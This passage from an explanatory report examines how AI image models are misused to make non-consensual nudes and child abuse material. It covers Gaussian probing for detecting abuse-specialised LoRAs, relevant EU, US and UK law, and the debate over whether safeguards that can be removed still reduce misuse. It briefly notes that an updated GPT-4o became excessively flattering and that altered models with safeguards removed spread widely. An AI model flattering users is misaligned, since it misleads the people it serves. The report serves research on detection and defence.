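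The need for such tests is growing. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, which collects reports of abuse material in the United States, received more than 1.5 million reports of AI-generated material in 2025, up from 67,000 in 2024. These figures count reports, not new images, and changes in how companies detect or report material could account for some of the increase.

In July 2026, researchers from MIT and Thorn announced Gaussian probing, a test that examines LoRAs without producing pictures (WebWire, *New method aims to keep kids safe from illegal AI-generated content*). The lead author, Vinith Suriyakumar, also led the study of concept resurgence.

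1. The program feeds random numbers into a model that has the LoRA attached, instead of a prompt.
2. It records how the LoRA changes the model's internal calculations at several points, and stops before the model produces a picture.
3. It averages these changes into a summary of what the LoRA does to the model.
4. It uses the summary to judge whether the LoRA resembles ones that specialise a model for abuse material, for other harmful pictures or for safe content.

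The method works because a LoRA changes the model's response to every input, not just to prompts for the subject it was made to draw. Someone who makes a LoRA for abuse material may give it an innocent name and description, but the file still has to change the model so that it produces such pictures. A host could therefore run the test when a user uploads a file, before anyone else can download it. The researchers say the test needs little enough computation to run on the thousands of variants published every month. It also spares reviewers from looking at the pictures.

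In tests on variants of three types of model, the method identified every LoRA that specialised a model for abuse material. A perfect score is weaker evidence if the test included few such LoRAs. If there were 50, for example, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 6%, because a method with that miss rate would have a one-in-twenty chance of finding them all. People who make these LoRAs may also change how they make them once hosts start using the method, although the researchers expect it to be harder to evade than some other auditing techniques.

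Gaussian probing checks whether a model has been specialised to produce abuse material, but a general model may also be able to produce it by combining concepts that it learned separately. The test also can't reach files that people exchange privately. Its main use is to help hosts and the police check shared LoRAs, which are an important part of the problem because many people can use one file.

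### What the law covers

European law covers both the images and the AI systems that make them. Directive 2024/1385 requires member states to make it a crime to produce or alter material that appears to show a person engaged in sexually explicit activities and then make it public without consent. On 16 June 2026, the European Parliament gave final approval to a change to the AI Act. According to Bouchaud and Semenzin, the change bans AI systems that are designed to make non-consensual intimate content or that lack reasonable safeguards against making it. The ban also covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material, and it applies both to companies that develop such systems and to people who use them to create intimate pictures of real people. It was due to take effect on 2 December 2026 if the Council of the EU formally adopted it, which the Council had not yet done in July.

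The part about reasonable safeguards matters most for open models. An image editor without any filter could fall under the ban even if its developer never meant it for nudification. The ban's meaning is less clear for a host that lets other people publish such an editor, or for a LoRA, which does nothing until someone attaches it to a model. Stan reports criticism that a ban on apps will miss upstream tools on sites like Hugging Face. According to Clubic's *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA* (2026), Sarah El Haïry, the French government's commissioner for children, referred AI Forensics' findings to the European Commission, the media regulator Arcom and Pharos, the police service for reporting illegal content online.

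Laws in the United States and Britain have focused on the images. Sharing non-consensual sexual images is illegal in both countries, and creating them is illegal in Britain and some US states. Transformer reported in 2026 that neither country had an explicit ban in force on distributing the tools used to make them, though Britain had passed one that it had not yet implemented. A person could therefore break the law by using a LoRA that someone else had shared legally.

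### Does making misuse harder prevent it?

Some people argue that a safeguard gives false assurance if anyone can easily remove it, and that control has to come from release decisions, hosting platforms and the law. The strongest evidence for this view is that altered models have been downloaded millions of times, which shows that a few people can remove a safeguard for a great many others.

A release also can't be taken back. Casper and colleagues illustrate this with two OpenAI models. After the company updated GPT-4o in April 2025, outside evaluators found that the model had become excessively flattering, and OpenAI returned to an earlier version. If OpenAI found a similar fault in gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight language model with more than three million downloads a month, it could publish a corrected version but couldn't recall the existing copies. Casper and colleagues recommend that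 developers release open models in stages, with limited access at first, so they can see how people use a model while they can still change their plans.

Withholding a new image generator's weights offers less protection than it first appears to, because capable models have been public since 2022 and will stay public. New releases still make a difference, because people who make deepfake variants take up newer generators. Hawkins and colleagues found such variants of Flux models as well as of the older Stable Diffusion.

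Others argue that most misuse is opportunistic, so even a safeguard that a skilled person can remove will prevent a lot of harm. Misuse spread when it became easier, which supports their view. Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year* reports that fake nudes mainly affected prominent women until 2023, when general-purpose models let people target anybody with a single photograph and no technical skill. If removing an obstacle brought in so many new offenders, restoring one might keep some of them out. The visitors to AI Forensics' Spaces also seem opportunistic, since they chose a free tool that required only a photograph and a sentence.

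Nudification businesses apparently also depend on being easy to find. Indicator's *AI nudifiers pivot to video and reach users* reports that they use mainstream platforms to reach customers and collect payments. They would have less reason to do so if they only needed customers determined enough to seek them out.

None of this measures how many people give up when a tool refuses. The 2023 change may not be reversible, because the tools that caused it still exist and people now know about them. Indicator also describes nudifiers as being as entrenched as ever, despite the closure of MrDeepFakes, a large site for sharing fake pornography. Someone refused by one website may find another within minutes, in which case the filter protects nobody unless most other sites have one too.

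Supporters of open models add that tight control would sacrifice real benefits. Bengio and colleagues list research, access, transparency and reproducibility among them, and Casper and colleagues mention that the release of DeepSeek's R1 language model let independent researchers study safety on a system close to the best available. Research on image safeguards has benefited too. Rando and colleagues could examine Stable Diffusion's filter because its code was public, and nearly all the experiments on erasure used open weights. Outsiders can't check OpenAI's or Google's image generators in the same way.

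The two positions overlap more than their supporters suggest. Removing an altered model from Hugging Face also works by making misuse harder, since it doesn't destroy existing copies. Casper and colleagues, who stress that releases are irreversible, still say that a model becomes much less accessible when sites stop serving it. The practical disagreement is about how much harder misuse has to be. A filter that makes nine in ten casual users give up would prevent many fake nudes of classmates and colleagues, but it would do little to stop groups that exchange child abuse material and are willing to spend weeks getting around it.

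A host such as Hugging Face could measure part of how users respond to filters by adding them to its image-editing Spaces in stages, in random order. It could then count how many blocked users stopped, how many reworded their requests and how many moved to a Space without a filter. It couldn't track people who left for another site, so researchers would also need traffic figures from those sites.
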